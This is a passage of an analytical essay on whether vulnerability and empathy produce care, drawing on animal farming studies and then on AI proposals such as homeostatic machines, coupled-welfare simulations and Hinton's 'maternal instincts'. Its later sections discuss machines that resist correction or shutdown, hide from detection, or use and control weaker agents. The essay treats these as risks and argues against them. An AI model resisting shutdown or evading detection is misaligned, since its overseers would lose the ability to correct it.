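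If shared vulnerability to harm produced concern, people should care about animals roughly in proportion to how much the animals can suffer. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, tested whether concern depends instead on how closely a species is related to humans. They analysed answers from 2,347 European adults about pairs of photographs drawn from 52 species, including humans, spiders, jellyfish and trees. Some participants chose the organism whose feelings they thought they could understand better, and others chose the one they would save first if both were in danger of death.

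A species' score was the share of its pairings in which people chose it. Empathy scores ranged from 0.91 down to 0.12, and compassion scores from 0.79 to 0.08. Both fell with evolutionary distance from humans, levelling off at species whose ancestors separated from ours around 600 million years ago. The two scores were closely correlated (.87), though compassion declined more slowly with distance.

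Miralles and colleagues think that people respond to features that look human, and that relatedness matters because our close relatives share more of these features. Starfish and sea squirts are more closely related to us than jellyfish and plants are, but they have no face, and it is hard to tell which end is the front. People felt about as little empathy for them as for jellyfish and plants.

It is harder to separate likeness to humans from the capacity to suffer, because an animal as unlike us as a sea squirt may also feel very little. But some of the compassion scores are hard to explain if people respond to the capacity to suffer. The oak scored well above other plants, although few people believe that trees feel pain, and the tick scored below everything else. Scores also declined gradually, with no sharp drop between animals that can probably suffer and those that probably can't. The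 design may exaggerate the decline, since people had to save one organism and abandon the other. Someone who cares a great deal about both a monkey and a frog might still save the monkey every time.

Likeness can't be the whole explanation either. Miralles and colleagues left out domestic animals, but dogs, pigs and cows are equally distant relatives of humans, and rabbits are closer to us than any of them. In Current Affairs' *Why Factory Farming is a Moral Atrocity* (2024), Lewis Bollard, who works on farm animal welfare, offers rabbits as a counterexample to the idea that people spare animals that are cute, or mammals, or pets, since rabbits are all three and people still farm them for meat. A pet rabbit and a farmed rabbit can look the same and suffer equally, but they differ in what people want from them and whether anyone knows them. This fits the finding that rats helped strangers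 of a strain they had lived with.

Learning about an animal can also make it seem less alien. *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* (Ragusa, 2025) reports that people often feel more compassion for octopuses, bees and fish after learning about their intelligence, cooperation or parental care. This suggests that people can discover a likeness they hadn't seen. They won't necessarily stop eating the animal, since most people already know that pigs are intelligent and many still eat them.

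### Where people are kinder

People's care for their pets is the clearest evidence that humans can be kind to beings that can't threaten them. Many owners pay to treat a sick dog and keep looking after it when it is too old to play or guard the house. Owners get company in return, and people have bred dogs to have flat faces because they like the look, even though some of these dogs struggle to breathe. But much of the care owners give goes well beyond what self-interest can explain.

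Anti-cruelty laws give some protection even to animals that nobody loves. According to Open Philanthropy, cruelty to animals is a felony in every US state and often carries a prison sentence of one to ten years. However, these laws typically exempt farm animals, so they do little for most of the animals under human control. Faunalytics counts at least 37 states that exempt "commonly accepted" farming practices, so confining a dog as tightly as farmers confine many pregnant pigs might be a crime even where confining the pigs is legal.

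Some laws limit the caging of farm animals. Since 2012 the European Union has prohibited bare battery cages, which could give each hen as little as 550 square centimetres, less than a sheet of A4 paper. It still permits larger cages with nests and perches, which must provide at least 750 square centimetres per hen. In 2018 nearly 63% of California's voters backed a law against selling eggs from caged hens, including eggs from other states. Humane World for Animals' *Farmed animal welfare* reports that more than 2,000 food companies have promised to remove cages for hens or pigs from their supply chains, though these promises don't guarantee that farms will change.

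Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* describes research suggesting that hens in cage-free systems spend substantially less time in pain than hens in battery cages. The research compares types of housing and doesn't measure what any ban on cages achieved. Cage-free hens may still live in crowded sheds with trimmed beaks, and hatcheries usually kill male chicks on the day they hatch because males don't lay eggs. Cage-free housing is an improvement, but it still falls well short of Hume's standard of gentle usage.

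The strongest case for optimism is that moral concern has widened over time. Charles Darwin, in a passage that Miralles and colleagues quote, called sympathy for animals "one of the latest moral acquisitions" and expected it to spread until it covered all sentient beings. The philosopher Peter Singer argued for this idea in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He thought altruism began among relatives and members of small groups. Once people had to justify their conduct to one another, they needed reasons that others could accept, and personal benefit was not enough. From an impartial point of view, their own group's interests count for no more than anyone else's. Singer thinks every animal that can suffer has interests, so the same reasoning applies to those animals.

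Singer argues that reason extends people's concern to beings they don't naturally feel for. In his view, a weaker being's capacity to suffer gives it a claim to concern, whether or not the stronger one can suffer too. His account therefore gives some reason to hope that people will treat animals better, without assuming that human vulnerability makes people kind.

History partly supports Singer. The British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822. Two years later, William Wilberforce and Thomas Buxton, who had campaigned against slavery, helped found the society that became the RSPCA. Yet two centuries later, the number of land animals that people slaughter is still rising faster than the human population.

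*Vegans are down animals are up*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that both trends can be real because people's purchases rarely reflect their moral beliefs. A shopper in a hurry looks at the price, and one person's decision to buy more expensive eggs affects very few hens. A law applies to every producer, so a voter may reasonably support a ban on eggs that she still buys. This explanation is plausible, and it means shopping habits understate how much people care. But voters have had decades to demand such laws, and most farming practices that Americans call unacceptable are still standard.

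### How far the lesson carries

Farming shows that ordinary, fairly kind people can know that an animal suffers as they do and still pay others to confine it. This adds to the history of tyrants because most people who eat chicken are no crueller than their neighbours, whereas Alexander of Pherae can look like a monster from another age. Like other evidence about humans, farming can't show how beings incapable of suffering would behave. Perhaps nobody would have thought of anti-cruelty laws without knowing what pain is like.

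Farming may not be a good model for other relationships, including the one between machines and people, because humans get food from the animals they farm. A powerful agent that wanted nothing from weaker beings would have no such reason to confine them, and people often treat animals well when they mainly want their company. This difference is not very reassuring, though, because slaveholders and feudal landlords also had something to gain from the people they controlled, and any agent with plans of its own may too.

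The objection that humans evolved as omnivores is less convincing. It helps explain why many people like meat, but not why farmers keep hens in cages, a practice that became common only in the twentieth century. About 11% of Rethink Priorities' sample described themselves as vegetarian or vegan, so people can resist the appetite. An agent without a taste for meat would lack this motive for harming animals, but that point repeats the objection about gain.

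The hardest objection to assess is that humans neglect animals because animals can't reason or plan as people do, and that a powerful agent would be gentler with beings more like itself. Castration doesn't hurt a pig less because the pig can't reason like a person, so pigs share human vulnerability to pain even though they lack human intelligence. If humans neglect them for lacking that intelligence, then kindness depends on similar intelligence, and the objection gives up the claim that shared vulnerability protects the weak.

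An objector could argue that beings able to describe their own suffering might expect better treatment than animals, which can't speak. Published accounts by former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano helped to turn the British public against the slave trade. But enslaved people had been able to speak all along, and the Atlantic trade had lasted about three centuries by the time Parliament banned Britain's part in it.

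## Artificial agents with needs of their own

Programmers can build simulated agents with and without needs and compare how they behave, which is impossible with farmers because every farmer has needs. Some researchers have also proposed building machines that can be harmed, hoping that such machines would treat people better.

### The case for vulnerable machines

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, argue that an intelligent machine should have its own goal of staying intact. Living things do this through *homeostasis*, which regulates the body to keep it in a condition that supports life. In animals with minds, feelings reflect how well this regulation is working. Man and Damasio think machines with a similar process might acquire something like feelings, and so come to care about what they do.

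A machine that cares what happens to itself doesn't necessarily care about anyone else. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that included Man and Damasio, argue that protecting people requires machines that are both vulnerable and fully empathic. They argue that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising feelings and performing suitable responses, and that this promotes "sociopathic behaviors".

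In *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable compares AI to human sociopaths, who learn how to respond to other people's emotions without sharing them. This learning does little to stop them from doing harm. Crable also notes that sociopaths, unlike machines, fear what might happen to themselves. Since sociopaths are vulnerable and still feel little concern for other people's pain, vulnerability alone is unlikely to make machines care about others.

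Damasio says an empathic machine must not only be vulnerable but also behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself", which is linked welfare. In the scheme Crable describes, the machine would track variables that represent its own health. Undesired actions would upset the balance of these variables, and good actions would steady it. The machine's needs would then protect people only because its designers had decided which actions should hurt it.

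### Two agents and one supply of food

Man and his colleague Naoto Yoshida have tested whether needs are enough without such a link. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) describes their first experiments, and *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) adds more. They based their simplest world on Frans de Waal's capuchins, which shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, controls the food, and the other, the Partner, can do nothing.

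Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At each step, an agent with High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until it gets food. The Possessor can eat, which sets its own energy to High, or pass the food, which sets the Partner's energy to High. If either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row, the run ends.

The Possessor learns by trial and error. It has a deficit, *D*, of 0.05 when its energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low, and it receives a reward whenever *D* falls. Yoshida and Man compared four conditions. In the first, the Possessor had only its own needs. In the second, it could also see the Partner's energy, a simple form of cognitive empathy. In the third, it couldn't see the Partner's energy, but the Partner's deficit counted towards its own:

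*D* = *D*_possessor + *w* · *D*_partner, with *w* = 0.5

In the fourth, it had both the link and the view of the Partner's energy.

Possessors rarely passed food in the first two conditions, and the runs were short. In the two linked conditions they learned to share, and both agents survived much longer. The agents had the same needs in every condition, so neither shared vulnerability nor knowing that the Partner was hungry was enough to make Possessors share food.

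Yoshida and Man explain the result with a diagram of every possible change of state. Eating always leaves the Possessor at High. If it passes the food while its own energy is High, it may drop to Low, and if it passes while its energy is Low, it stays hungry. The rules imply these average deficits one step later, where lower is better:

| Possessor's energy | Partner's energy | No link, eats | No link, passes | Link, eats | Link, passes |
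|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| High | Low | 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.55 | 0.37 |
| Low | High | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.22 | 3.02 |
| Low | Low | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.55 | 3.02 |

Without a link, eating is better in every row, and the Partner's energy doesn't change the numbers, so seeing it gives the Possessor no reason to act differently. With a link, passing is better when the Possessor is well fed and the Partner is hungry. A linked Possessor that couldn't see the Partner's energy couldn't tell when the Partner was hungry, so it passed food often and gave the Partner more than it needed. One that could see that energy was more likely to pass food when the Partner was hungry.

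The unlinked Possessor let the Partner starve to avoid a small, brief risk of going hungry. When the Possessor was well fed, passing the food gave it a one-in-ten chance of going hungry, and it could eat at the next step. Any *w* above 0.1 would then have made passing the better choice.

Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two larger worlds. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions to reach the Partner. In the other, both agents moved around a field and gathered food, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until the other fed it. The agents in the field had the same needs, faced the same danger and depended on each other for rescue, but without a link they didn't learn to help.

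The field also seems to count against reciprocity, but the agents discounted future rewards too heavily to test it properly. Each had an accident about once in 2,000 steps, and the learning method reduced the value of future rewards by 1% per step, so a favour returned 500 steps later was worth less than 1% of its full value. Agents that discounted future rewards less, or needed rescuing more often, might have learned to help each other for selfish reasons.

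### What likeness added

In those experiments, the Possessor had direct access to the Partner's state. People and animals have to work out what others feel from their faces, voices and movements. In the 2025 paper, Yoshida and Man therefore gave each agent an "expression", five numbers that depended on its energy and were visible to the other agent. Both agents turned energy into expressions in the same way.

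The Possessor knew its own energy and could see its own expression, so it could learn to infer energy from expression. It then applied what it had learned to the Partner. This worked because the two agents were alike. If the Partner's expressions had followed different rules, the Possessor would have misread them.

The Possessor's likeness to the Partner let it read the Partner correctly, but this didn't make it share unless a link also gave it a motive. In the row of five positions, runs lasted only about 350 steps on average when the Possessor could read the Partner but had no link to it, and about 2,600 to 2,800 steps when it had both. When Yoshida and Man left out the training, so that the linked Possessor's readings were arbitrary, runs lasted about 1,100 to 1,200 steps.

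A machine may also learn what hurts people by training on enough human conversation, even if it is unlike them and has no feelings of its own. In *Processed Empathy*, O'Driscoll and Dechant (2026) accept that a chatbot can detect that a user is sad and predict a comforting reply, although they insist that it feels nothing.

### How far the link can be trusted

Yoshida and Man built the link in by hand, which limits what their results can prove. The Partner could affect the unlinked Possessor's reward only through the Possessor's own energy, so the Possessor's failure to share follows almost directly from the design. The experiments still show that needs and knowledge together don't necessarily produce concern, but not how a link might arise in a machine whose designers hadn't added one.

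A smaller replication has the same limit. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, built an agent that doesn't learn but chooses actions by predicting their effect on its own internal state. It started with one item of food and an energy level of 0.55, while its partner's level was 0.20. Seeing the partner's need made no difference. When the partner's distress was linked to the agent's own state, the agent switched from eating the food to passing it once that distress counted about 0.91 times as much as its own. The agent and its partner ended with energy levels of 0.79 and 0.19 without the link, and 0.54 and 0.44 with a link slightly above that threshold.

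Helping stopped when Sanyal cut the link, and also when he fed it a false reading of the partner's energy. In a second world, where the agent had to fetch food and carry it down a corridor, a link strength of 0.25 was enough to make it help as long as moving and staying alive used little energy. When they used more, the agent didn't help at any strength tested, up to 1. Linked welfare may therefore not lead an agent to help the weak when helping takes a lot of energy, much as a drought can stop herders from keeping their promises to each other.

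These worlds also leave out the easiest way to escape another's distress, which is to ignore it. A landlord troubled by her tenant's damp room can stop answering his calls, but a linked Possessor can reduce the part of its deficit that comes from the Partner only by feeding the Partner. A more capable machine might find it could ignore the signal or change the formula. Batson's experiments allowed for this kind of escape by giving human helpers an easy way to leave. We would learn more about machines from a similar test than from another world without an exit.

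### Whether vulnerability would make machines safer

O'Driscoll and Dechant take the strongest position on mortality, arguing that empathy comes from the shared fragility of living things and that an entity that "cannot die cannot care" in the sense that therapy requires. They borrow a comparison from Bekkers and Ciaunica: a computer can simulate a rainstorm perfectly without getting wet.

O'Driscoll and Dechant may be right if "care" means a feeling that only mortal creatures can have, but the weak also need to know how a machine will act. A machine could protect people reliably without feeling anything for them, while being mortal doesn't stop a landlord from evicting her tenant. Their practical worry is companion chatbots that keep lonely users talking because the makers profit from it. This is a serious danger, but making the chatbot mortal wouldn't remove it, because the makers would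 still profit.

Their argument also counts against the proposal to build vulnerable machines. They reject the assumption that mental states can run on any hardware, so a variable labelled "health" would presumably not be a real need, just as simulated rain is not wet. Man and Damasio are more hopeful about artificial equivalents of feeling. The food-sharing experiments can't settle this disagreement because they measure only the agents' behavior.

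Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to derive care from vulnerability itself. An agent that can break down or die has to keep its future options open. Other agents can widen those options by cooperating or narrow them by competing. An agent that plans far enough ahead should therefore help others stay capable, and may come to treat reliable partners as extensions of itself.

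This is a version of the argument from reciprocity, and it has the same weakness. A machine that needed people to repair it and supply its electricity would have a reason to keep them well. It would lose that reason once it could do these things itself, even if it could still break down. Infants and people with dementia would be worse off from the start, because they can seldom be relied on to help the machine. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite Yoshida and Man's work in support, but all the agents in that work had needs, and only the linked ones helped.

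Vulnerability could also make a machine more dangerous. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent with a motive to persist might resist attempts to correct it or shut it down. Crable adds that threatening a machine with shutdown could teach it to avoid detection. Hobbes expected frightened people to behave in much the same way. Epicurus thought that an invulnerable being would have no cause for anger.

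Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that machines powerful enough to reshape the world, but with no stake in it, may be the greater danger. They have a point, since a machine without needs could also resist shutdown if it had plans to finish. But this doesn't mean that a need to survive would be a safeguard. Such a need would give the machine another reason to resist, which would remain after its plans were complete.

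### Machines as mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, focuses on care instead of vulnerability. In August 2025 he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he thinks people can't keep machines subservient once machines are smarter than people. He suggests people instead relate to them as a child does to its mother.

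Hinton's proposal depends on linked welfare. A mother's reason for looking after her baby isn't that she could starve too or that the baby might retaliate. Kinship explains how such care evolved in animals, but machines aren't our relatives, so their designers would have to produce the motive another way. According to ABC 17 News, Hinton said it isn't clear to him how to do this technically. He expects that most caring machines wouldn't want to lose the instinct "because they don't want us to die." This is a reasonable argument about a machine that already cares, since it could foresee what would happen to us if it stopped, but it doesn't explain how to make a machine care in the first place.

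The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejects the comparison to a mother. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that she called it "the wrong way to frame it" and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Even a devoted mother decides what her child eats and when it goes to bed. If a machine ran adults' lives this way, they might be safe and well fed but lose control over most of what matters to them. Hinton could answer that a good mother wants her child to become independent, but humans may never match the machine's abilities.

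TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) describes an argument between Hinton and cognitive scientists over whether AI is a new kind of being or a tool for making predictions. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) treats humans as the parents and AI as the child, and recommends that humans gradually loosen their control as AI matures. But parents usually let go after years of seeing how a child behaves, and a machine might become powerful before people had good evidence that it cared about them.

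*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) combines both views. In a small simulated world, a "mother" network teaches a "child" network to look after people who get thirsty. The child never gets thirsty and earns rewards from a task of its own. It must bring water within two steps of a request, replacing the water first if it is poisoned. Balogh proves that if neither a learner's goals nor its inputs depend on what happens to the people affected, it will learn the same behaviour whichever actions harm them, so concern for them has to come from outside its own rewards.

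Balogh's child has a separate part of its network that estimates how much harm each action could lead to, and blocks harmful actions if a better one is available. The child's own rewards decide only among the actions that remain, so even a large reward can't override the block. In Yoshida and Man's formula, relieving the Partner's hunger is worth about 1.5 to the Possessor, and relieving the Possessor's own hunger is worth about 2.9, so a hungry Possessor eats first. Any other large enough reward could also outweigh the Partner's hunger.

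In Balogh's tests, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, even after the mother had gone. The child shares no needs with the people it serves, so in this small world good treatment doesn't require shared vulnerability. But Balogh decided in advance what would count as harm, and the child had only 27 kinds of situation to judge. He also prevented the child's later learning from changing the veto, and he has no general proof that the child would choose to keep it. Hinton's expectation that caring machines would want to go on caring therefore remains untested.

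### The Shepherd Test

In *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) describe a "Shepherd Test" of whether a machine treats less capable agents as people treat animals, caring for them, controlling them and using them for its own ends, while reflecting on whether this is right. They imagine, for example, a household robot that shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that keeps breaking down and a simulated pet that wants to recharge. The main robot's rewards depend only on how well the household runs, so any help it gives the others beyond what this requires is voluntary.

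The test by Bouneffouf and colleagues measures whether a machine has crossed what they call a potentially dangerous threshold, not whether it is good. But they also say that a machine that passed would recognise the risks of "domesticating" humans and avoid them. Their formal criterion doesn't support this. It scores the machine from 0 to 1 on using weaker agents, controlling them, caring for them without direct benefit, and protecting itself. The required level of care only has to fall within some middle range, but the machine needs scores well above one half for use, control and self-protection, so one that looked after weaker agents and never used them would fail. The formula has no score for moral reflection.

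People who adore their dogs and pay for hens to be kept in cages would probably meet this standard. Bouneffouf and colleagues may be right that a machine able to manage such relationships would be highly intelligent, but anyone hoping for gentle treatment should want it to score much lower on use and higher on care than people do.

They also want the machine to pursue its own survival, because they think its moral choices would otherwise lack the weight that human ones have. A machine with something to lose would face harder choices, and those choices could show how much it cared about weaker agents. But the need to survive would also give it a reason to sacrifice weaker agents. In the household example, Bouneffouf and colleagues test for self-preservation by checking whether the robot refuses to help the others when its battery is low.
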